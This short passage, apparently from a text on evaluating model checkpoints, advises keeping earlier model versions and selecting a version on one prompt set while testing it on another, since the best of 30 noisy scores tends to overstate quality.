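These checks are useful only if the developer saves earlier versions of the model and is willing to go back to one. The developer should choose the version using one set of prompts and test it on another, because the highest of 30 noisy scores will usually overstate how good that version is.
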